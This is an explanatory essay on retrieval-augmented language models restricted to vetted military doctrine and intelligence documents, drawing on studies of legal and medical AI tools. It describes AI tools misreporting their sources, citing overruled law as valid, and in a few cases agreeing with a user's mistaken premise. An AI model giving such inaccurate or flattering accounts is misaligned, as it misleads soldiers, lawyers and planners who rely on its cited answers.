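# Restricting a Language Model to Vetted Doctrine and Intelligence Documents

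## How a model is restricted to approved documents, and what that is meant to guarantee

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Armed forces now use such models to answer questions about doctrine, regulations and intelligence reports, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software first searches the documents it is allowed to use, called the system's holdings, for passages relevant to the question. It then gives those passages to the model, which writes an answer and, in most systems, cites them. A document in the holdings is vetted if a responsible authority has approved it for inclusion, though some of its statements may be false or no longer in force.

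A military user who asks a general-purpose chatbot about artillery safety cannot tell whether the answer comes from a manual, a novel or no source at all. If the model is restricted to the right manuals, its answers should contain only what those manuals support. But the restriction applies to the text that goes into the model, and does not by itself prevent unsupported claims in the output.

The largest deployments are American, but the idea has spread to Russia. According to Kommersant's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (November 2026), more than 2,000 people in over 35 central command bodies can use the Russian Defence Ministry's language model to search and summarise legislation. The ministry is now building a RAG system over its internal documents and plans to add ministerial orders and manuals next.

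### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, is to come next. Software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds, none of which includes checking the text against facts.

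The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In the main phase, software runs the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token slightly more probable. Further training makes the model's replies more helpful. The information that the weights retain from training is called parametric knowledge. It has no index, edition dates or record of sources, and nobody can simply delete an outdated rule from it when a regulation changes. A model is answering closed-book when it relies only on parametric knowledge, without retrieved passages.

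Military users mostly get this knowledge from models that others trained. An engineer on the Army's CamoGPT chatbot told Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, that his team trains no language models and only hosts published ones from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. He said a model trained on the Army's own material would handle its acronyms and doctrine much better. Many US field manuals are public, so the companies' training text probably included some of them, in whatever editions were online, as well as other armies' manuals and a lot of amateur debate about both.

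### From a document to a cited answer

Suppose a planner wants to know whether a class 70 vehicle can cross a certain bridge, invented here as an example. NATO armies give each vehicle and bridge a number called its military load classification, and a vehicle may ordinarily cross if its number is no higher than the bridge's. An engineer patrol rated this bridge at class 80 in March, and the patrol's report is in the holdings. A typical system handles the question as follows.

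1. Well before anyone asks, software splits each document into passages, commonly a few hundred words long. The sentence with the bridge's rating lands in one passage. The cover page with the report's date may land in another.
2. Software indexes the passages. A keyword index records which words occur where. A vector index relies on a second model that turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
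3. When the question arrives, software processes it in the same way and retrieves the passages that match it best, perhaps five or twenty out of many thousands.
4. Software assembles a prompt, which is the whole text that the model receives. It contains the question, the retrieved passages with a label on each, and an instruction such as "answer only from the passages below and cite them".
5. The model generates an answer, one token at a time, exactly as it would without the passages.
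6. The system attaches citations. In many systems the model writes the label of a passage after a claim, as part of the same text. In others a separate program matches the finished sentences to passages afterwards.

The documents are approved before the first step, and no later step repeats the approval. A citation can also be wrong when the model writes the label itself. The model generates the label by probability, like the rest of its text, and can put it after a sentence that the cited passage does not contain.

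Press accounts often describe such systems as "trained on" military documents, which blurs the difference between training, which changes a model's weights, and retrieval, which changes only the prompt. IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, which relays an interview in WIRED, describes the Army's VictorBot as trained on operational data from Ukraine and Iran and also as citing the discussion threads behind each answer. The difference matters when an order is withdrawn, because an administrator can remove it from a retrieval index in an afternoon but has no comparable way to remove it from the weights.

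### Approved holdings, uploaded files and web search

The same six steps run on any text, so a buyer cannot tell from the word "RAG" on a product page who chose the documents. Who chooses them varies a great deal among current systems.

Some systems, such as the Army recruiting chatbot Staff Sgt. Star, search only documents that an authority has chosen. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes the chatbot as drawing on a curated base of approved business processes and system guidance. Recruiters can ask it which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. VICTOR, the platform that includes VictorBot, has a broader aim. In U.S. Army Combined Arms Command's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026), the officer in charge says it is meant to combine AI with the Army's doctrine library and the experience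 of its soldiers. A first group of users received it in August 2026, and the command was aiming for a launch to the whole force in the fall. Some of the soldiers' experience comes from forum posts, which VictorBot also searches. A post by a sergeant who has configured the jammer in question may be more useful than the manual, but it is vetted only if someone with authority has approved it.

In a second kind of system, the user supplies the files. A draft, a colleague's notes or last year's edition becomes part of the collection the model draws on once the user uploads it, at least for that conversation. Web search is less restrictive still, because it can add whatever a search engine returns to the model's prompt.

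CamoGPT lets users add their own documents, though its use of internal doctrine can make it look restricted to an approved set. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (January 2026) reports that thousands of people use it daily for answers that draw on internal doctrine and training material. CDAO, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, describes the tool's RAG feature as a service for uploading individual documents or collections. Users can also assemble files in a shared workspace and invite others to it. CDAO lists the tool as a prototype and "an experiment only". The Army told DefenseScoop that it would keep CamoGPT as a research and development platform, particularly for testing AI agents, while a separate workspace with more than 23 approved commercial models serves the whole Army. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence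 Office* (2026) dates the name change to 13 November and adds that existing programs continue.

GenAI.mil is far larger and, in its general form, is not a restricted system. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon opened the platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform* (Smith, 2026) summarises Marine Corps guidance that lists retrieval from "user-provided materials" alongside web grounding, which adds search results to the prompt. The newer ChatGPT version follows the same pattern and centres on chat, files, projects and custom assistants, according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez). BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some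 service members dislike the web component because they worry that cached Google results, which the platform includes by default, could corrupt its answers.

Many people are exposed to these differences. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported a senior official's statement to a September 2026 conference that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and about half a million used it nearly every day. A day later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer that is hard to reconcile with the first. The department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks, where the documents will include intelligence reports. In October an official described GenAI.mil as a way to bring models to the department's existing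 data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). If that happens on a large scale, deciding which repositories count as approved will become urgent.

### What the restriction is supposed to guarantee

In its announcement of GenAI.mil, the War Department (2025) wrote that Gemini's RAG and web grounding serve "to ensure outputs are reliable" and that they dramatically reduce the risk of hallucination. A hallucination is a false statement, or a false assertion that a source supports a statement. Ensuring reliability is a much stronger claim than reducing risk, because a reduced risk can still leave some hallucinations. The Army's chief technology officer made a similarly strong claim about VictorBot, saying its design grounds every response in verifiable Army records.

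The strong version can be put exactly. Let *H* be the set of passages in the holdings, and let an answer *A* consist of separate claims. The guarantee is then:

*For every claim c in A, there is a passage h in H such that c follows from h.*

A claim "follows" from a passage if a reader who accepts the passage, read alone, must also accept the claim. This standard is strict enough that useful answers can fail it. MeriTalk recounts a hypothetical from Garrett Lee, an executive at the software company Broadcom. A system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness figures and deployment plans answers a question about which units will struggle over the next 60 days. No single document contains that assessment. Lee was worried about secrecy, because the combined answer may be more sensitive than any of the documents behind it, but the example is also a problem for the guarantee.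 A looser standard could allow claims that follow from several passages together. Even then, a forecast of which units will struggle is a judgement, and a reader could accept all the documents, agree that they make the forecast likely, and still not have to accept it.

The guarantee is only that the approved documents support each claim in the answer, even if the claim is false. An answer that repeats a document's error meets it. So does an answer that quotes a rule correctly but leaves out the exception in the next paragraph, because the guarantee doesn't cover omissions.

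### Why the design does not deliver it

The model in step 5 draws its answer from a probability distribution:

*P(answer | question, passages; weights)*

The vertical bar means "given", and the semicolon sets off the weights, which stay fixed while the system runs. Because the model works token by token, this probability is a product with one factor for each token *t*:

*P(t₁ | question, passages; weights) × P(t₂ | t₁, question, passages; weights) × …*

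Restricting the model to approved documents changes one term in these expressions, the passages. The weights appear in every factor and are the same ones the model would use without retrieved passages. They determine how strongly a passage affects the next token, and they supply whatever the passages leave unspecified.

The restriction also doesn't rule out any sentence. To obtain each factor, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *s*, and software converts the scores into probabilities by dividing *eˢ* for that token by the sum of *eˢ* over all tokens. Since *eˢ* is always greater than zero, every token has some probability, and so does every possible sentence. With the March report in the prompt, the probability that the model writes "80" for the bridge's class may rise from a few percent to 99 percent, but other numbers keep the remaining 1 percent. In practice, software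 often discards the least probable tokens before it draws one, or always takes the most probable, which makes many sentences impossible. But the software selects tokens by the model's scores, without checking the holdings, so a false number with a high score can still appear.

The instruction to use only the passages does not change this, because it is more text in the prompt and works by shifting probabilities, often by a lot. The hard case is when retrieval misses the March report altogether. The best outcome then is for the system to abstain, which means declining to answer because the passages do not contain the answer. But the model still has to produce a next token, and a plausible load class is among the candidates.

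A system that only displayed passages word for word would meet the guarantee, because every claim would follow from a passage. But that system would be a search engine, and much of what the Army wants is to get away from search engines. The Combined Arms Command promises soldiers "synthesized answers" so that they don't have to search several repositories. To synthesize an answer, the model has to write new sentences, any of which could depart from the source.

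### Correct, grounded and misgrounded

When a system that cites documents gives a wrong answer, whoever has to repair it most needs to know whether the system misreported the documents or the documents themselves were wrong or out of date. Suppose a flood in April damaged one of the bridge's piers, and the bridge can now carry only class 40, but no report of the flood has reached the holdings. An answer that accurately reports the holdings would then overstate what the bridge can carry.

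A claim is correct if it is true of the world and relevant to the question. "A class 70 vehicle cannot cross" is correct.

A claim is grounded if its cited source supports it. The claim "The bridge is class 80", cited to the March report, is grounded. But it is false, and a driver who relies on it may take a vehicle onto a bridge that can't carry it. Under the definition above, the claim is a hallucination even though the model copied its source exactly.

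A claim is misgrounded if the source cited for it does not support it. For example, the claim "Two vehicles may cross together" is misgrounded if the cited March report allowed only one vehicle on the bridge at a time.

An answer would be both correct and misgrounded if it stated that the bridge is class 40 but cited the March report, which gives the class as 80. A planner who checked the report might well reject the true figure in favour of the false one. A claim without a citation is neither grounded nor misgrounded, whether or not it is true. A claim whose citation fails to support it can still satisfy the guarantee if another passage in the holdings does.

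### What a true answer needs

Four conditions have to hold together before the planner gets an answer worth having:

- The document is true and current. The March report was true when the patrol wrote it and is not true now.
- Software retrieves the right passage. If an engineer did file a flood report, it helps only if it comes up for a question that never mentions floods.
- The answer matches the passage. The model must not turn "one vehicle at a time" into "two", or drop the limit.
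- The passage bears on the question. A rating for the bridge two kilometres upstream can be current, retrieved and faithfully copied, and of no use.

Vetting only partly meets the first condition, because a document can become outdated after an authority approves it. It helps indirectly with the second and fourth, since a smaller and cleaner collection contains fewer distracting passages. It has no effect on the third. This is why legal research tools that retrieve from genuine case law have still produced false and misgrounded answers, and there is no obvious reason to expect different results from a library of field manuals.

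### Targeting, rules of engagement and planning

A wrong answer to a recruiter's question about a waiver wastes some time, but the Army has larger uses in mind. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* lists among its aims for AI supporting commanders' decisions and speeding up the "fires kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. That work extends well beyond RAG, but a document system could easily supply information for one step in that sequence, such as whether a building is on a no-strike list. If the list is out of date, the system could give an answer that matches its documents but leads to a strike on a protected site.

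An answer drawn from rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, can mislead by omission. The rules consist largely of permissions with conditions attached, and a condition may appear in another paragraph, an annex or a later order. If software separates a permission from its condition and retrieves only the permission, the model can wrongly tell a soldier that he may fire, even though every claim in its answer is grounded in the retrieved text.

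The length of planning documents matters because each added claim may be unsupported. In an Army staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal (2026), intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages once the staff used a model, while in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. If, for illustration, each page made ten claims and each claim independently had a 99 percent chance of following from a source, a three-page summary would have about a 74 percent chance of containing no unsupported claims, and a 20-page summary about a 13 percent chance.

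The same staff fed the model's summaries back into the system for reference. By the third day, it was projecting the enemy's order of march and tempo five days ahead, with recommended objectives. The account describes this as the exercise's most significant discovery, and it may have been useful. But no report can entail what an enemy will do in the future, so the guarantee could never have covered this output. Feeding summaries back also undermines the idea of a source, because the model can then cite its own summaries. If Monday's summary contains an unsupported claim, Wednesday's answer can cite that summary and count as grounded, even though nothing outside the model ever supported the claim.

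Doctrine may be open to a mild form of the same loop. Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* reports that the Army's doctrine writers use AI tools, first CamoGPT and now GenAI.mil, to generate ideas, edit prose and analyse reports from exercises. They remain the authors, and the Army still issues the manuals under its authority. But someone who traces an answer back to a manual can no longer assume that every phrase in the manual came from a person.

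For now, the formal safeguard is that users check the output. The Marine Corps message that Smith summarises, issued six weeks after the launch announcement, warns that outputs may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete. It requires users to verify results independently before using them in official products, and holds them accountable for what they produce. A staff officer with an afternoon can verify a page or two. But the Combined Arms Command is designing VICTOR for leaders who make split-second decisions under extreme pressure, and they will have much less time to check the source.

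## How restricted legal and medical tools have performed

By late 2023, American law firms could buy language models that answered from curated collections of cases and statutes. The publishers selling them promised that trusted documents would prevent or nearly eliminate hallucinations. Researchers, mostly at Stanford, then tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. Each tool answered at least one question in six falsely or with a citation that did not support the answer.

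Legal documents ought to suit this method. Publishers pay editors to maintain the collections, and services such as Thomson Reuters' KeyCite and LexisNexis' Shepard's flag decisions that a later court has overruled. Few armies are likely to have anything as thorough for their orders and reports.

### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023 and advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its assistant did not make up facts because it either answered from known, reliable sources or did not answer. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, said on a podcast that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero".

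The value of these promises depended on what each company meant by a hallucination. Dahn's full remark, reprinted in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), ends with his point that made-up case names and statutes had become rare. LexisNexis promised only that a linked citation leads to a real document. Magesh, Surani and colleagues objected in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that a tool could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, and still be free of hallucinations by that standard. They counted misgrounded claims as hallucinations, as well as false ones.

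### How the researchers tested the tools

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which answered without retrieving documents. They registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before the main tests, so that they could not choose questions based on the tools' performance. They finished most of the runs within a month and tested Westlaw's tool in late May, so the results describe the products as they were in spring 2024.

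The questions fell into four groups:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from practice papers for the bar exam.
- 70 depended on place or time. One asked whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit, a group of federal courts, requires employers to help an employee whose disability makes commuting difficult.
- 22 rested on a false premise. In one of them the user wants a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.
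- 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote a particular opinion.

The researchers scored every answer by hand, since they could often judge a citation only by reading the case. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and its key claims cited valid, relevant authority. They called it incomplete if the tool declined to answer, didn't address the question or stated correct law without citing anything. All other answers counted as hallucinated, including long and otherwise good answers with a single false statement. The scoring was lenient in one respect, because a correct answer to only part of the question still counted as correct.

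They also used "grounded" in a stricter sense than computer scientists usually do. The cited case had to support the claim and be law that applied to the question. If a tool accurately copied a rule from the wrong state's courts, they scored the answer as misgrounded.

Three people did the initial scoring. A fourth, who had only the written criteria to go on, rescored a random sample of 48 answers and gave the same label to 85.4 percent of them. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

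*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

The scorers' kappa was 0.77, which is substantial agreement by the usual conventions. It implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37 percent of answers. But the scorers differed on one answer in seven, so a gap of two or three points between tools is weak evidence that one is better.

### The results

| Tool | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
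|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes, treatises and practical guidance | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes, regulations and editors' notes | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | How-to guides and articles by staff lawyers | about 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped. The most informative comparison is with Westlaw's tool, which appeared to run on GPT-4 and hallucinated ten percentage points less often. Even this gap is hard to interpret, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Without that instruction, it might have declined to answer some of the questions it got wrong.

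Westlaw's answers were the longest, but length probably explains only part of its higher hallucination rate. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21 percent of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44 percent of Westlaw's. If every word carried the same risk as in a Lexis+ AI answer, about 31 percent of Westlaw's 350-word answers would contain a hallucination. The same calculation gives only about 17 percent for Ask Practical Law AI's short answers, but its actual rate was far higher.

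Hallucination rates were high for ordinary research questions and somewhat higher where the law varied by place or time. The tools did best on questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI, for example, corrected a question that relied on an outdated time limit for certain lawsuits and cited the amended statute. These questions were a little easier to score well on, because a tool earned credit just for reporting that it had found no relevant sources.

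### What a narrow collection bought

Ask Practical Law AI is the closest of the three to what many military buyers have in mind, because it searched only a vetted library. That library, Practical Law, held more than 90,000 resources that over 650 lawyers had written and curated. Thomson Reuters said the tool returned information only from that library.

The tool gave incomplete answers to 62 percent of the questions, and it was unreliable even when it answered in full. Since 17 percent of all its responses were hallucinated and only 38 percent were complete, about 45 percent of its complete answers were hallucinated (17 divided by 38). This estimate is based on about 77 answers and has a margin of error of 11 points either way. It is consistent with Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, which reports that among direct answers the tool hallucinated about as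 often as GPT-4 and more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters reasonably objected that Practical Law, a collection of guides, templates and checklists, should not be used to research cases and statutes. Many of the questions lay outside the collection, so declining them was right. The three products also differed in their models and search software, either of which could have affected the error rate, so the study cannot isolate the effect of a smaller collection.

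Still, the objection explains the refusals much better than the errors. In several published examples, the article that the tool cited contained the right answer. One question was whether courts in the Fifth Circuit would let the government keep people under a domestic violence restraining order from buying guns. The tool answered yes. Its source reported a federal ban on possessing guns, but added in the next sentence that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had struck the ban down. In another answer, the tool presented a legal test for abortion restrictions as current law, although all three articles it cited discussed the reversal of that test and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

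Vetting could not have prevented these two errors, because the articles were accurate and up to date. The same kind of omission could happen with an army's rules of engagement.

### What the wrong answers looked like

The tools more often misreported real documents than invented cases entirely. The researchers considered misreporting potentially more dangerous because it is harder to notice. A lawyer who clicks on the link finds a genuine case on the right subject and can discover the error only by reading it carefully.

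Some answers stated the opposite of what a court decided. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood*, a California case about a sale of property on condition that nobody run a grocery store there. The trial court found the condition unenforceable, and the appeal court reversed that finding, but the tool said the court had found the condition potentially unfair and unenforceable. The opinion describes both views, so a model that draws on the wrong passage can produce a fluent summary of the overturned one.

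Others attributed one party's words to the court. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over the online game *Second Life*, the opinion recounts the company's announcement that it would recognise players' rights in what they created. Westlaw's answer presented this as the court's recognition of those rights. The model had the relevant passage, which plainly named the company.

The tools had particular trouble with overruled law. Lexis+ AI described a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good authority for searching a car without a warrant when the driver has no identification. It cited *People v. Lopez* as support, but that case overruled *Arturo D.* on this point. The answer would pass a check that the cited case exists and a check that the case discusses the rule.

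A few answers contained invented rules. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of a federal bankruptcy rule as making certain filing deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court would lose the power to hear a late complaint. The rule has no such paragraph. The researchers traced the idea to a 1996 court decision that the tool had retrieved and that was probably out of date. The tool had presented a doubtful statement from that decision as the text of the rule, which is a more authoritative source.

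One of Westlaw's safeguards may have made errors harder to find. The tool repeatedly stated propositions from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software added citations after the model had written its answer and left out any case with a red flag in KeyCite. If so, the safeguard removed the citation but left the bad law in the answer. A military system that hides links to withdrawn orders but still gives the model their text would have the same weakness.

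### Where the errors came from

The companies did not disclose how their systems worked, but all three tools displayed the documents they had retrieved. The researchers compared these documents with the answers to propose likely causes of the hallucinations, though they could not see exactly which passages the model had received. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinated answers to which each cause contributed. An answer could have more than one cause.

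| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means the software missed the best available source. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude. The two ideas are unrelated, but the phrases look alike, and software that searches by similarity is prone to this kind of confusion. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI retrieved a real case whose plaintiff was named William Luther and presented it as one of the judge's notable opinions.

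Software sometimes has to identify the subject of a question before it can search well. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The legal tool Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on the law of negligence. A search could fail in the same way on a question about whether a convoy may use a certain road, if the answer is in a document about bridge repairs or fuel.

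An inapplicable authority may come from the wrong jurisdiction, concern the wrong statute or no longer be valid. Better labelling of documents could prevent some of these errors, and armies have a very similar problem with superseded doctrine. Reasoning errors are more worrying for a buyer who is relying on the documents. They contributed to about half of Ask Practical Law AI's hallucinations and 61 percent of Westlaw's, even though the material Westlaw retrieved often seemed relevant and helpful.

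### The vendors' replies and the dispute over the products

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Critics objected that the two tools it compared were different kinds of product. In one example published by the researchers, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. Greg Lambert, a law firm's chief knowledge officer, put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which correctly answered that she had not dissented.

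Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw product. The company then granted access, and in June a revised preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) added the results. The Westlaw product, which Thomson Reuters had called the right tool for the work, gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often. The critics had been right about the comparison, but the new results did not support the claim that hallucinations had almost disappeared.

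Dahn responded that Thomson Reuters' internal tests showed about 90 percent accuracy on the questions customers actually ask, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The two results need not conflict, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and did not claim that their rates applied to everyday use. But they also noted that the legal AI companies published no benchmark results, so outsiders could not check Thomson Reuters' figure. If 90 percent is right, a lawyer who asks ten questions a day should still expect about one inaccurate answer among them.

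LexisNexis told LawSites that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, that the researchers had defined the term broadly, and that an upgrade in late April had dealt with many of the problems. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) still advertised the study's finding that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as a rival's tool.

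Thomson Reuters also softened its claims of near-perfection. In *AI on Trial*, Colbert, one of its product executives, insisted that the company had always told customers never to use the tools in place of thorough research. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed replacing "hallucination" with "errors", since many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. This is a reasonable concern, because a reader watching for invented cases will not be looking for a real case with its outcome reversed. But if a seller has promised no hallucinations in the narrow sense, changing the term does not show customers how many errors remain.

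### Later tests of legal tools

The journal version of the Stanford study appeared in April 2025, but its measurements are the same ones from spring 2024. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026), an article about alleged errors by newer Westlaw and Lexis tools, advises caution because the researchers had apparently tested older versions. General-purpose models have also improved greatly since then, so 17 and 33 percent are not reliable as current rates for these products.

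*VLAIR* (2025), a more recent study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared three legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT, which could search the web, and with practising lawyers who did not use generative AI. Vals AI collected the answers from the legal tools and ChatGPT in July 2025, and the lawyers answered the same questions. Six large law firms helped supply 200 questions with model answers, and Vals AI later discarded one question. Lawyers and law librarians scored the responses without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 percent, and clarity for 10 percent.

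The AI tools scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. On accuracy alone, the three legal tools averaged 80 percent, the same as ChatGPT, which searched the open web. The legal tools' specialised databases improved their citations, which scored six points higher than ChatGPT's on average. This is a modest benefit of restricting the sources, because a lawyer can check a claim faster with a good citation. On questions that needed the latest information, ChatGPT had the better citations, presumably because the legal tools' databases were less up to date.

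The scoring also rewarded behaviour that a restricted system is supposed to avoid. In eight cases ChatGPT could not find the right document, admitted this, and answered from its own knowledge anyway, which often earned it partial marks. A law firm may welcome such an answer, but it would breach the design of a military system built to answer only from approved documents. A buyer who relied on the headline score would not see this problem.

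Vals AI's percentages cannot be compared with Stanford's to measure progress. Vals AI asked different questions, measured accuracy rather than hallucination rates, and told the tools which jurisdiction to search, which made retrieval easier. Scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not fall. There were only 14 such questions, but they resemble a common military problem, in which an alliance rule, a national rule and a theatre order all apply to the same operation.

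Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing from the report. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If companies tend to withdraw when they do badly, the published average will be too high. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one participant was its customer.

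A trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) is more encouraging about retrieval. Law students did realistic legal tasks using Vincent AI (a RAG tool), a reasoning model without retrieval, or no AI. Their work contained about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as with no AI, and more with the reasoning model. These results reflect the students as well as the tools, because students could correct errors they noticed before handing in their work.

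Researchers have since begun to score individual claims instead of whole answers. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* introduces a set of French and English questions from experts and lay people. Current legal RAG systems tested on it still showed weaknesses in both retrieval and generation. In the Stanford results, a long answer with one mistake counted the same as an answer that was wrong throughout, and scoring by claim would distinguish the two.

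### Evidence from medicine

The legal studies compare finished products, so they cannot separate the effect of the documents from that of the rest of the system. Nishisako and colleagues (2025, *JMIR Cancer*) came closer by building chatbots on the same models and varying the sources they used to answer questions about cancer. Some retrieved from Japan's national cancer information service, some from Google results, and some had no retrieval. The chatbots with the curated source hallucinated least, and those without retrieval hallucinated by far the most.

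This is better evidence for curation than anything in the legal studies, because the models stayed the same while the sources changed. As in the legal studies, the curated chatbots left more questions unanswered. The questions came from patients' everyday concerns, which a public information service covers in clear, self-contained pages, whereas case law and intelligence reports are much less tidy.

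Retrieval can also make medical answers worse. Kim and colleagues (2025) had medical experts examine answers to patients' questions and exam-style questions, generated with and without RAG. Standard retrieval often made the answers slightly less factual and less complete. Most of the retrieved passages were irrelevant, and the models were poor at picking out the useful ones. Even when every source is respectable medical literature, a passage about the wrong condition can still lead the model to a wrong answer.

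Together, the two studies suggest that a curated source helps most when it contains a direct answer and the software finds it. Adding thousands of approved but marginally relevant documents to a military system could reduce the benefit.

### What carries over to military documents

The error rates do not carry over to military tools, because they come from difficult legal questions and, in the Stanford study, from models that are now far out of date. A current model with a small set of clear regulations might do much better. The recruiting chatbot Staff Sgt. Star has a narrow task, answering questions about waivers. Magesh and colleagues thought tools with narrow tasks would be far easier to evaluate than tools that accept any question.

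The kinds of error these tools make are a better guide, though they apply more to some military documents than to others. Doctrine manuals mostly state rules directly, so a model has fewer chances to confuse a rule with a losing argument. Intelligence reports are more like court opinions because they record what a prisoner claimed, what a partner service believes and which explanations the analyst rejected. A model that presented a company's announcement as a court's ruling could also present a prisoner's claim that a road is clear of mines as the report's own finding. The citation would still lead to a real, vetted report that contains almost the same words.

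Military documents, like legal ones, contain conflicts of authority, and armies may have weaker tools for handling them. Lexis+ AI cited an overruled case as good law even though it had access to Shepard's, which tracks whether cases have been overruled. A temporary order may change one paragraph of a manual without being noted in the manual, so the software would have no indication that the paragraph is no longer in force.

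The legal tests could not show how secrecy affects a model's answers when retrieval fails. Much American case law is public, and a model has probably seen a lot of it in training, so ChatGPT could sometimes recover part of the answer from that knowledge. It cannot have learned the contents of a secret report written last week, so it would be guessing about enemy positions.

Lawyers also work in a setting that exposes some of their mistakes. Magesh and colleagues wrote that lawyers must either verify every claim and lose much of the time saved, or skip the checks and risk neglecting their professional duties. If a lawyer skips them, the opposing side and the judge still have good reason to look up the citations. A staff officer's plan may have no reader with a similar reason to check it before troops act on it.

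## Choosing the documents and keeping them current

In February 2026 the US Army described a case in which an AI tool wrote a question for a doctrine test based on an outdated manual. Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, reported that the error was noticed only because the person preparing the test was an expert on the topic.

It is unclear whether the tool retrieved the old manual or reproduced it from what the model learned in training. But a rule admitting only approved documents would not have kept the manual out, because the Army had approved it when issuing it. Anyone choosing documents for such a system needs to know what approval certifies, which differs between manuals and intelligence reports.

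### What approval certifies

A doctrine manual has authority because a headquarters has issued it. In the US Army, doctrine publications set out principles, field manuals cover tactics and procedures, and techniques publications describe particular methods. Joint publications, which apply to all the services, generally take precedence over one service's manuals if they conflict. Regulations and orders are binding, whereas doctrine leaves room for a commander's judgement. Approval makes each of these documents the issuer's official position until the issuer changes, replaces or withdraws it. A reader cannot tell from an old copy whether this has happened.

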